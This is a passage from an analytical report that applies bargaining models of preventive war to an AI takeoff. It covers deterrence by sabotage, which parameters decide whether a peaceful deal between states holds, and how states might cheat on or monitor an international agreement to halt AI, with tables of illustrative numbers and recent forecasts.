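The left-hand side is the loss the declining state can expect to avoid. The right-hand side contains the risk of escalation and the compensation that state would give up. The table shows the shift needed, leaving out the smaller costs of carrying out the attack.

| Risk of all-out war | 30% chance of preventing the shift | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
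| 10% | 24 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| 20% | 42 points | 21 points | 14 points |

No shift in power is large enough to make an open war worthwhile if the war would do each side damage worth half of the stakes. Sabotage that carries a 10 percent risk of such a war can be worthwhile once the shift exceeds 12 percentage points, if the attack is more likely than not to succeed. Deterrence that prevents a deliberate nuclear war may therefore do little to stop sabotage.

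The value of an attack also depends on whether it prevents the shift or only postpones it. Postponing a 40-point shift by six months is worth less than 1 percent of the stakes to the declining state, so even a 2 percent risk of all-out war would outweigh the benefit. But if the declining state is six months behind and keeps working on its own AI, a six-month delay eliminates the lead. Sabotage is therefore most tempting for a close follower, provided that the victim does not sabotage the follower in return.

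### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building an international order on this threat. The order is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to dominate the world through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage whether they feared that the project would succeed or that its developers would lose control of it.

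Sabotage, unlike a promise of restraint, lets the declining state enforce a limit while it still has the power to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are already close to this situation because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. It recommends keeping the situation stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, placing AI infrastructure far from cities and making data centres more transparent to rivals.

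Governments have considered preventive attacks before. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme but did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The example shows that the temptation to attack is real and that states can resist it.

Rivals might not carry out the threat, for several reasons. IAPS's review points out that China might fear American retaliation, especially after an attack on American soil. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing models, which would make sabotage unnecessary. There is also no obvious line between acceptable AI research and a bid for dominance, so a leader could expand its computing power in steps too small to seem worth risking a war over.

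Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it were sure that nobody would respond. A state could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits are and leave time to negotiate.

Other objections concern how the leader would respond. It could move its AI work into protected sites or spread it across many of them. It could treat the threats as a bluff, or hawkish politicians could refuse to look weak. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But Delaney thinks a China alarmed enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make a deal easier.

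He turns these considerations into three estimates:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence;
- a 60 percent chance that, if so, China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks;
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

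Multiplied together, Delaney's estimates give about a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The estimates are rough, but the second and third are useful because they separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds. By these estimates, there is about a 42 percent chance that China would both fear an American superintelligence and act against it, and the United States would not back down in four out of ten of those cases. That leaves roughly a 17 percent chance of a confrontation in which neither side has yielded.

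The policy advice depends on the preferred outcome. A supporter of mutual sabotage would want AI projects to remain somewhat visible and vulnerable, since a rival that cannot disrupt them quietly may turn to open force. Someone who wanted the United States to race ahead would protect its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks better methods of verifying AI agreements are worthwhile in either case.

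### Making an attack less attractive

RAND, which published Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attack, has also approached the problem from the target's side. Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House volume sorts the possible defences into three groups. Each corresponds to a different part of the sabotage condition:

- Protecting, hiding or duplicating AI facilities lowers s, the chance that an attack prevents the shift.
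- Threatening retaliation raises the price of an attack, though it may also raise the chance that a small attack grows into a war.
- Offering transparency or shared technology improves the terms of peace, so the declining state has less to gain by attacking.

Retaliation works best against an open strike, because everyone can see who launched it. A state that suffers a cyberattack or covert sabotage may not know whom to punish, so threats of retaliation are least reliable against the attacks that take the fewest resources to carry out.

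## Which parameters decide whether the bargain holds

The condition for a breakdown takes the shift in power as given. Powell acknowledged that the models he compared do not explain such shifts, and he called for work on what produces them. Takeoff models can partly explain the shifts that AI might produce. Assigning a number to each step, from software growth to the losses from war, makes it possible to calculate whether a deal can survive and which numbers most affect the result. The results are illustrative because several of the numbers are guesses.

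### One run of the whole chain

1. Growth: the leader's software follows the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculated, with nine doublings in about 17 months.
2. The gap between rivals: the follower is six months behind on the same path, so the capability ratio (R) rises from 2.5 to 50.
3. The chance of winning: if the decisiveness exponent (m) is 0.5, the leader's chance of winning a war goes from 61.3 to 87.6 percent, a shift of about 26 percentage points.
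4. The comparison with the cost of conflict: war destroys 20 percent of the stakes, whoever wins, and the discount factor is 0.96 a year. The shift would have to exceed about 30 points to break the deal.

The deal can survive, but only narrowly, because the declining state can get at most about 34 percent of the stakes by waiting, compared with an expected 31 percent by attacking now. An attack today would have a 38.7 percent chance of success, and a fifth of the prize would be lost in the fighting. If the state waits, it can receive at most all the benefits of the next 17 months, worth 5.7 percent of the stakes, and then whatever the leader could not secure by fighting, worth another 28.2 percent.

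The threshold comes from Krainin's approach to long shifts, so a shift below it makes a peaceful deal possible but not certain. The calculation also assumes that the leader keeps its advantage after the 17 months.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of m and other costs of war.

| Decisiveness exponent (m) | Leader's chance of winning, start and end | Shift | Threshold if war destroys 5% | Threshold if war destroys 20% | Threshold if war destroys 50% |
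|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.3%, 59.7% | 7.4 points | 8.8 points | 29.7 points | no shift is large enough |
| 0.3 | 56.8%, 76.4% | 19.6 points | 9.0 points | 30.0 points | no shift is large enough |
| 0.5 | 61.3%, 87.6% | 26.4 points | 9.3 points | 30.2 points | no shift is large enough |
| 1 | 71.4%, 98.0% | 26.6 points | 9.9 points | 30.9 points | no shift is large enough |

If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the deal can survive in every row. If war destroys only a twentieth, the deal can survive only when m is 0.1, because there is much less surplus to offset the shift in power. If war destroys half, the declining state prefers peace even when it expects to become powerless. With m at 0.5, the deal breaks if war destroys less than about 18 percent of the stakes.

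Doubling m from 0.5 to 1 hardly changes the shift. A higher m makes the coming 50-fold lead more decisive, but it also makes the leader's current 2.5-fold lead more decisive. When m is 1, the leader starts with a 71.4 percent chance of winning and can gain at most 28.6 points more. That is less than the threshold, so no lead could be large enough to break this deal. The shift is largest, at about 28 points, when m is around 0.7.

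The balance of power barely changes in the first six months. A declining state that waited six months would face a remaining shift of about 26 points and a threshold of 28, so the margin would narrow but the deal could still hold.

### What AI counts for today

In the table, today's 2.5-fold lead in AI already affects who would win a war. But armed forces may still use AI so little that the lead makes no military difference yet. The odds would then be even today, and the takeoff would shift them by the full effect of a 50-fold lead, rather than only the effect of the lead growing from 2.5 to 50. With m at 0.5, the shift grows from 26 to 38 points and the deal breaks, as it does for any m above about 0.35.

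 If AI counts for little today and later gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, the shift is close to 50 points.

Other military advantages matter in a similar way. When m is 0.5, a 20-fold increase in R multiplies the leader's odds of winning by about 4.5, wherever those odds start:

| Leader's chance of winning today | Chance after the takeoff | Shift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 69% | 36 points | 29 points |
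| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 30 points |
| 61% | 88% | 26 points | 30 points |

The same AI progress breaks the bargain if the leader in AI is otherwise the weaker military power, but not if it is already the stronger one. Extra strength changes the odds of winning a war most when the two sides are nearly equal, and a weaker state passes through that range as it overtakes its rival.

### How strongly software accelerates

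If progress does not accelerate, none of this happens. With a fixed lag, the ratio stays at 2.5, so the shift is zero for every value of m. (The exception is if the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths.)

The strength of the acceleration depends on the returns to research (r). The table keeps m at 0.5 and compares the two states after the leader's ninth doubling. The second and fourth rows use the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

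| Returns to research (r) | Time for nine doublings | Final capability ratio | Shift | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41 months | 2.5 | none | 38 points |
| 1.2 | 25 months | 11 | 15 points | 33 points |
| 1.4 (baseline) | 17 months | 50 | 26 points | 30 points |
| 1.9 | 10 months | about 300 | 33 points | 28 points |

A higher r makes the deal more fragile because it widens the gap between the leader and the follower and shortens the time in which the leader can compensate the follower. The first effect is much larger. If r is below 1, progress slows and a follower with a fixed lag closes the gap, so the AI leader becomes the declining state.

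An r just below 1 is not complete protection, because of the help from other industries that Davidson and colleagues modelled.

### When the acceleration stops

The choice to end the calculation at the ninth doubling strongly affects whether the deal breaks. The ratio between the two states is about 35 after 17.0 months and 50 after 17.3 months. With m at 0.5, the ratio has to reach about 120 to break the deal, which would take less than three more weeks on the same path.

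If software can improve only 100-fold before it reaches its limit, the shift is 18 points and the deal can survive. If it can improve 10,000-fold, the leader reaches the limit after 18.5 months with a lead of about 650-fold. The shift is then 35 points, above the 31-point threshold. A million-fold limit gives a shift of 38 points.

The gap could stop widening sooner if each round of improvement had a minimum length, which Ord showed would rule out runaway growth. Suppose each round doubles software quality and takes at least a month. A six-month lead then settles at six doublings, or a 64-fold gap, and the deal can survive at every value of m if AI already has its full military weight. A two-month minimum would limit the gap to eightfold.

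### Why the lag matters so little

In the baseline with m at 0.5, the follower's lag has little effect on the size of the shift, which is about 25 points for a lag of four months and 26 for six or eight. A longer lag increases both today's lead and the final lead, and the two effects nearly cancel.

With m at 1, a shorter lag is more dangerous. If the follower is four months behind instead of six, the leader starts with a 65 percent chance of winning instead of 71. That leaves it more to gain, and the shift of 31 points just exceeds the threshold.

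The lag matters more if AI has no military weight today, because then nothing offsets the larger final lead. With m at 0.5, the shift is 33 points for a four-month lag and 40 for an eight-month lag.

The bargain can also break if the lag grows during the takeoff. If the leader stopped sharing its best models and the follower fell from six months behind to ten, the shift would grow from 26 to 31 points, enough to break the bargain. Governments should therefore worry more about anything that could suddenly increase the lag than about its current length.

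### Patience and growth

The more the two states care about the future, the less a year or two of generous payments can do to preserve the bargain. With m at 0.5, raising the discount factor to 0.99 lowers the threshold from 30 to about 26 points, almost exactly the size of the shift. Lowering the discount factor to 0.90 raises the threshold to 39 points, slightly more than the leader has left to gain.

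Expected economic growth works like extra patience. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year for ten years after the power shift, the threshold would fall to about 25 points, and the deal would break for m of 0.5 or 1. Growth of 20 percent a year for ten years, starting today, would be just enough to have the same effect.

These changes are small compared with the effect of the cost of war. They reverse the result only because the baseline is so close to the threshold.

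### If the rising state sets the terms

The results so far assume that the declining state gets the best peace it could hope for. If the rising state instead makes all the offers and keeps the whole surplus, the baseline deal breaks once power shifts by more than about 3.6 points in a year. With m at 0.5, the leader gains 7.6 points in the first year, so its rival attacks immediately.

Even an m of 0.1 is no longer low enough to save the deal. Power shifts by only 1.7 points in the first year, which the leader can offset with that year's benefits, but then by 5.7 points in the next five months, which it cannot. The war comes a year later, just before the fastest part of the takeoff.

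The prospect of a destructive war also protects the bargain less, because the declining state ends up with no more than its war payoff whether or not it fights. If war would destroy half the stakes, the threshold rises only to 6.7 points a year, which is still less than the first-year shift when m is 0.5.

Between these extremes, the bargain depends on how much of the later surplus the declining state can count on. If that state receives all the benefits until the shift is complete, the deal survives only if it can also count on at least 84 percent of the later surplus when m is 0.5, about 58 percent when m is 0.3, or about 11 percent when m is 0.1. An even split of that surplus would fail in the first two cases.

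A leader able to take 90 percent of the stakes would therefore have to settle for about 73 percent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests two ways to make such restraint believable. Better lie detection might show whether leaders meant to keep their word, and a superintelligence could refuse to help its own country disempower others. Both are speculative, and a rival would need to check that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could train it away.

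### Ranking the parameters

The table ranks the parameters by how many points each one moves the shift or the threshold while the others stay at their baseline values, with m at 0.5. Where there are no published estimates, the range is illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | Effect | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of war | 5% to 50% of the stakes | threshold rises from 9 points until no shift is large enough | very poor: no estimates for a war between leading AI powers |
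| Returns to research (r) | 1.0 to 1.9 | shift rises from zero to 33 points | weak: a few studies with wide ranges |
| Declining state's share of the later surplus | none to all | threshold rises from 5 to 30 points | theory gives the limits, but no data show where governments would fall |
| Decisiveness exponent (m) | 0.1 to 1 | shift varies from 7 to 28 points | weak: old battles, combined with guesses about AI |
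| Total software improvement possible | 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold | shift rises from 18 to 38 points | very poor: nobody knows the limit |
| Discount factor (δ) | 0.90 to 0.99 a year | threshold falls from 39 to 26 points | weak: governments' patience is hard to observe |
| AI's military weight today | full to none | shift rises from 26 to 38 points | weak: little public evidence |
| Economic growth after the shift | none to 30% a year for ten years | threshold falls from 30 to 25 points | disputed: models disagree widely |
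| Follower's lag | 4 to 8 months | shift stays between 25 and 26 points | fairly good for public models, poor for private ones |

The destructiveness of war matters most because, when the declining state gets the best possible terms, the bargain can survive any shift in power if war would be destructive enough. If war would do little damage, even modest shifts could break the bargain. The returns to research come second because a fixed lag between the states produces no shift in power unless progress accelerates.

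Changing one parameter at a time misses some combined effects. Changing m and AI's present military weight together can move the shift from 7 points to 48, a wider range than either produces alone. If the rising state sets the terms, the cost of war matters much less.

The lag is the best-measured parameter but matters least in this calculation. Researchers can measure it by testing public models, but only a war would test how decisive a 50-fold lead would be. Measuring the returns to research is more promising, because AI companies already hold much of the necessary data. Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to report such data to governments and independent auditors.

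### What the calculation leaves out

Powell notes that his condition extends easily to more than two players, but applying it would require knowing what each could secure by fighting, which depends on who would join whom. Two followers that fought together could reduce the leader's chance of winning, but they might disagree about which of them should bear the burden of stopping it.

Private companies own the most advanced AI systems. A government that cannot direct those companies may get little military benefit from their lead, which would lower m. It may also struggle to make promises on their behalf. If a company hides its progress, the government might not realize how fast its own power is growing.

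AI could strengthen defence as well as attack. Chan and colleagues expect that in cyberspace, threats and protections could both advance at the speed of AI. In biology, the attacker may have the advantage, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

Fearon shows that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of possible deals, while a defensive advantage widens it. If AI lowered an attacker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, whichever side attacks, the threshold in the baseline example would rise from 30 to more than 40 points, because the declining state would gain less by attacking today and the rising state could demand less later. If AI instead raised the attacker's chance by 5 points, the threshold would fall to about 20 and the deal would break.

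Not every offensive advantage has this effect. Fearon points out that some military technologies make both total victory and total defeat more likely. States that care most about survival may then find war less attractive, which makes a deal easier.

The last omission is the possibility that the lead is temporary. If software reached its limit at the leader's ninth doubling and the follower caught up, the leader's chance of winning would drop from 88 to 50 percent within six months. A shift that fast breaks the deal if it exceeds about 26 points, and this one is 38 points. At its peak, the leader could expect 70 percent of the stakes by attacking and at most 61 percent by waiting.

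A follower that foresaw this would attack today rather than wait for the peak, because it could expect 31 percent of the stakes by attacking now. If the leader attacked at the peak, the follower would end up with about 15 percent, even if it had received every benefit until then. The baseline deal can survive a 50-fold lead if the lead is permanent, but not if both sides expect it to disappear.

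## How much a state could gain by secretly breaking an AI agreement

An agreement to stop advancing AI would keep a takeoff from shifting power, but only while both states kept to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, propose such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available. If one state secretly carried on, power would shift by an amount that depended on how long the other state took to notice and respond.

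### A three-month head start

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) calls this interval the breakout time, meaning how long a state can build weapons before its rival can observe the buildup or react to it. For a secret breach, the breakout time is the period in Powell's condition, because the other state cannot revise the deal any sooner. It lasts until the other state responds, since a government that discovers a breach still has to establish what happened and restart its own AI programme.

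Suppose two states have equally capable AI when the agreement begins, and one of them secretly keeps developing its AI for three months. If its software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, the capability ratio reaches 2^(3/4.5), or about 1.6. With a decisiveness exponent (m) of 1, the cheating state's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 61 percent. If the honest state discovers the cheating and resumes work where it stopped, it will still be three months behind.

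Suppose two states have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. A three-month shift in power would rule out any peaceful deal only if it changed one state's chance of winning by more than about 26 percentage points. The table shows how close a three-month breach would come to that threshold at different rates of AI progress.

| Yearly improvement in software | Capability ratio after three months | Shift in power if m is 1 |
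|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 7 points |
| 6.3 times (doubling every 4.5 months) | 1.6 | 11 points |
| 16 times | 2.0 | 17 points |
| 60 times | 2.8 | 24 points |

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis measures how quickly the minimum training computation needed to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. That range corresponds to shifts of 4 to 29 points, so only its upper end crosses the threshold.

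These rates describe how quickly developers can catch up to capabilities that somebody has already achieved. A cheating state that started level with its rival would instead have to advance the frontier, with no leader to learn from. The rates would be more relevant if the agreement made both states give up systems they already had, since a cheater could then rebuild something it knew was possible. The rates may also be too high, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the benchmark questions.

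A smaller breach can still give the cheating state a reason to demand better terms. Suppose the agreement gives each state half the stakes and a war would leave only four-fifths of them. The cheating state would then rather fight than keep its half once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent, because 62.5 percent of four-fifths is one half. That is a shift of 12.5 points from even odds. Between 12.5 and 26 points, the honest state can still keep the peace by making concessions. Three months of cheating would make the demands credible at 60-fold progress but would fall just short at 6.3-fold progress.

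### Stopping before or after the acceleration

The same three months would matter far more if the agreement took effect late in a takeoff. In the next table's scenario, both states stop at the same point on Chan and colleagues' accelerating path, then one secretly continues along it.

| When both states stop | Ratio after three secret months | Shift if m is 1 | Time until the shift reaches 12.5 points |
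|---|---|---|---|
| Before progress accelerates | 1.6 | 11 points | 3.3 months |
| After three doublings | 3.1 | 25.5 points | 1.5 months |
| After six doublings | about 60 | 48 points | 3 weeks |

An inspection system that is fast enough today could be much too slow a year or so into an acceleration in AI progress. This is a strong argument for reaching an agreement early, when slower monitoring can still protect it.

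The calculation favors the cheater because it assumes that a secret project would have as much computing power as an open one. *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, an online discussion of enforcement, cites a paper's claim that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of even 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than 1 percent of the chips in the world, and about a thirteenth of what the average leading American AI company had at the end of 2025. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power (λ = 0.5), a project of that size would need about a year, instead of 3.3 months, to shift power by 12.5 points. If it rises in proportion to computing power, the project would need more than three years.

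### How a violation would come to light

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A state might try to avoid monitoring by spreading its work over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that with an additional limit on memory, evasion would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

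Such an operation would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report it. The coalition would also track most existing chips from the start, and either leading state could demand inspections. MIRI concludes that the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion doesn't cover how soon it would be discovered, so three months remains an assumption. The proposal also depends on finding the chips in the first place, and a state that had hidden a large stock before the agreement began would have a better chance of escaping notice.

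### Deterring a breach, and attacking on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study power shifts that states choose to create, and argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments rather than economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates this with Japan and Germany in the 1980s. Their economies were catching up with that of the United States, but the United States never saw them as a threat because neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons. Iran was not catching up economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

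Military investments take time to pay off, so a rival that sees one can attack before the weapons are ready. A state that expects this has no reason to invest, so in Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect transparency keeps the peace. If the investment might go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to build in secret and finish before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the other state has built nothing.

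Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme. According to a comment under Kocher's article, the political scientist David Lake objected that everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, which leaves little room for uncertainty to explain the war. But the administration's belief was wrong, so detection still failed, and better inspections would have helped only if Washington had trusted them.

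An honest state might do better to attack even if it thinks its rival is probably keeping the agreement. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stakes and each side is equally likely to win. An attack today is then worth 40 percent of the stakes to the honest state, and peace with a rival that keeps the agreement is worth 50 percent. If the agreement began after the sixth doubling and the rival is cheating, three more months of peace would leave the honest state with at most about 22 percent. The honest state therefore does better to attack if it thinks the chance of cheating is above roughly 35 percent. If states attacked whenever their suspicion passed that level, up to about two-thirds of the attacks could hit a state that had kept its word.

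If the agreement began before the acceleration, the honest state would do worse by attacking, even if it were certain of the cheating, provided that it could count on keeping the surplus afterwards. It could then expect about half the stakes after the breach, compared with 40 from fighting. This makes war on suspicion less likely, but it also makes the threat of war too weak to deter the breach. The honest state would need a smaller penalty that it would be willing to carry out, such as resuming its own AI development.

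### When neither side gains enough by cheating

In Fearon's model of arming, states reach stability in a different way. In each period, two states decide whether to build another unit of arms, and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and each state knows the other's aims and costs. If the states are alike and the buildup isn't too expensive, they keep building until one extra unit would no longer make an attack worthwhile.

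In one of Fearon's examples, a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, and it gains by attacking if that chance exceeds about 59 percent. If each state has two units of arms, a state that secretly built a third would have a 60 percent chance of winning and would attack. If each has three, secretly building a fourth would give a state only a 57 percent chance, so both states stop at three.

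An agreement cannot keep states that start with fewer arms below this level. In simpler models of arms races, a state that has been cheated can punish the cheater by building more arms in later rounds, but in Fearon's model the cheater may already have conquered it. Arms control can still help states reduce needlessly high levels together, or agree on monitoring that shortens the breakout time and so makes lower levels of arms safe.

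His result assumes that military strength grows by addition, which may not be true of AI software. When both sides add the same number of weapons, their forces become relatively more equal and the odds move towards even. One hidden tank matters less when each side has a thousand than when each has three. But software progress multiplies existing capability. At the 4.5-month pace, three months of work improves it by about 60 percent, whether the two states start from today's systems or from ones a thousand times better. Higher capability therefore gives no extra protection against cheating, and if progress accelerates, cheating becomes more rewarding.

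A hidden cluster of chips, like a hidden force of tanks, would add proportionally less to a state's total if both states already had large legal stocks. But those legal stocks would also give a state much more computing power to use if it openly abandoned the agreement.

A further difficulty arises when one state wants to expand and the other only wants security. If the security-seeking state always kept up its defenses, its rival would gain nothing by arming, but then the security-seeking state could save money by cutting its defenses. Fearon finds that neither can settle on a predictable policy, so there is always some chance that the expansionist state arms while the other does not. In his five numerical examples, the total chance of war stays below 2 percent. An inspection agency could face the same problem if years without violations led governments to cut its budget.

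### What models of AI agreements add

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy a safe system takes nearly the whole prize, worth V, while an unsafe system ruins both states. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each state loses 100 if it is unsafe. Deploying first is then worth 0.8V − 20 − 10, and letting the other state deploy first is worth −20.

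The expected catastrophe, −20, appears on both sides and cancels out. A state would therefore rather lead than follow once V exceeds 12.5, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. When V is between 12.5 and 37.5, both states race even though the expected result is a loss. A worse catastrophe would raise the upper threshold but not the lower one, widening this range.

This result assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy at the same risk. While an agreement holds, waiting means neither state deploys, so the fear of catastrophe does restrain both. Tan's model is therefore most relevant to agreements that their members expect to collapse.

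Tan argues that reliable verification would slow the race while both states were still far from AGI, because neither would have to fear that the other was about to finish. But near the end, a state that could see its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Tan does not derive this argument from the equations, but it is plausible and qualifies Debs and Monteiro's result. Transparency keeps the peace if a state that sees a threat can stop it, but may cause a rush if the state can only try to finish first.

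Tan proposes combining verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive 40 percent to remove the incentive to deploy too early. But the winner would have to share the prize after gaining a decisive advantage, which is the kind of promise rivals have least reason to believe. Tan also proposes that a developer deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment and lose it if the system lacks a safety certificate. The deposit doesn't rely on a later promise, but for full protection it would have to be twice the loss each state would suffer in the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay.

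*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* asks instead when two states would choose to pause. Each makes a single choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas give two thresholds:

- If the other state pauses, pausing is the better choice once a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good.
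- If the other state races, pausing is the better choice only once a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad.

Between these two thresholds, either a joint pause or a race can last, depending on what each state expects the other to do. If losing the race safely were worth 30 percent as much as winning it, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore help here too.

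In the model, states never discover a breach and respond to it. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time. If monitoring and a quick response cut that figure to 60 percent, with the risk of catastrophe when the racer wins still at 15 percent, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.1. Even states that feared a catastrophe much less than they valued victory would then keep to a pause if they expected their rival to do the same.

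## How uncertainty about takeoff enters the bargain

The calculations so far mostly assume that both states know how much power will shift. A real government has to act on a forecast, whether it is considering an attack, sabotage or an agreement.

Powell's condition uses the expected shift, so a 10 percent chance of a 60-point shift, with no shift otherwise, counts as 6 points.

If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the threshold for a takeoff of about a year and a half is near 30 points, so peace becomes impossible only if the declining state thinks a 60-point shift is at least about 50 percent likely. If war would destroy only a twentieth, the threshold is near 9 points, and a probability of about 15 percent for the same 60-point shift is enough.

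A government's best guess can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour. If a government sees an 80 percent chance of no shift and a 20 percent chance of a 60-point shift, its best guess is probably no shift, but the average shift is 12 points.

### Waiting for evidence

The average leaves out the possibility of deciding later. Suppose the odds are even today and war would destroy a fifth of the stakes. If AI progress accelerates, the leader's chance of winning will reach 95 percent within a year. If it doesn't, the odds will stay even. The declining state receives all of the first year's benefits for as long as the peace lasts, and it can count on the whole surplus afterwards. (These numbers are illustrative.)

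An attack today is worth 40 percent of the stakes to the declining state. Peace is worth about 62 percent without an acceleration and 27 percent with one. If the state won't learn until the end of the year whether it faces an acceleration, it should attack now when it thinks the chance of one is above 62.5 percent.

Now suppose clear evidence arrives after six months, when the leader's chance of winning has reached only 55 percent. The declining state could attack then and expect about 37 percent of the stakes, 3 points less than from attacking today. Waiting is better unless the state already thinks the probability of an acceleration is above 89 percent.

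The table also shows what happens if the rising state will keep the whole surplus after the first year.

| Who keeps the later surplus | Belief that justifies attacking now, if evidence will come in time | The same, if evidence will come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state | 89% | 62.5% |
| Rising state | 47% | 7% |

Waiting is worth less in the second row because the peace it preserves is hardly better than a war.

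Early evidence of an acceleration can make war less likely or more likely, depending on how probable a state already thinks the acceleration is. A state that thinks it 70 percent likely and expects no warning attacks at once. With a warning system, that state waits and attacks only if it is warned, so the risk of war falls from 100 to 70 percent. But a state that thinks the acceleration 50 percent likely would keep the peace if it expected no warning. A warning system leads it to attack if it is warned, so the risk of war rises from zero to 50 percent.

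The leader can also take away its rival's reason to wait. If the leader starts moving its data centres to protected sites, the rival may expect that by the time it has good evidence, it will no longer be able to attack. In the second row of the table, the belief needed to justify an immediate attack would then fall from 47 to 7 percent.

In the 17-month takeoff with a decisiveness exponent of 0.5, power shifts by less than 8 points in the first year, so a government could wait that long to learn more and lose little. But power shifts by almost 19 more points in the next five months.

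The measurements may not help much either. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), co-written with other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff speed over the following year. He thought disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and test. Observers might then be unable to tell steady progress from acceleration.

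### When the two sides hold different forecasts

Whether a declining state attacks preventively depends on what it believes. If it expects a large shift in power, it may attack even if its rival expects none. The rival would see little reason to offer compensation and might take a request for it as extortion. The rival could insist that no acceleration is coming, but it would have reason to say so even if one were coming.

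A declining state that doubts the forecasts has no reason to attack early, but it may refuse the rising state's later demands. Suppose the rising state comes to believe that it has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, while the declining state still thinks the odds are even. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the rising state expects to get 72 percent of their original value by fighting, and the declining state expects 40 percent. These add up to 112 percent, so no division satisfies both. With losses of this size, no deal is possible once the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

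Rendall and colleagues consider such mutual confidence a real danger. For instance, a cyberattack could cripple one side's forces before a confrontation without that side knowing.

Disagreement about who will pull ahead can also keep the peace for a time, because if each state expects to gain on the other, both would rather fight later than now. Confidence in Washington and Beijing about their own AI programmes may therefore make an early war less likely, even though at most one of them can be right. If each instead expected to fall behind, both would have a reason to strike first.

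### How far forecasters disagree

Most published forecasts give the date of a milestone, but the bargain depends mainly on how much power shifts afterwards. The date still matters because it determines how long the declining state can benefit from peace before the shift. If the shift began in 2050, the years before it would account for about 62 percent of the total value of the stakes. A state that expected to receive all of that value would have no reason to fight today for 40 percent of the total, even if it expected to lose everything after the shift began. If the shift began in mid-2028, the years before it would account for only about 7 percent.

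Forecasters disagree by about that much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a panel called LEAP. Panellists estimated the chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in which year.

The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo also gave a date for full automation of AI research in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

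| Forecast | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | year in which most panellists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | median of 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | arrival of an automated coder | median of mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | full automation of AI research | median of the end of 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | arrival of an automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
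| Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | time from an automated coder to superintelligence | 30% chance of under a year, 60% of under three years |

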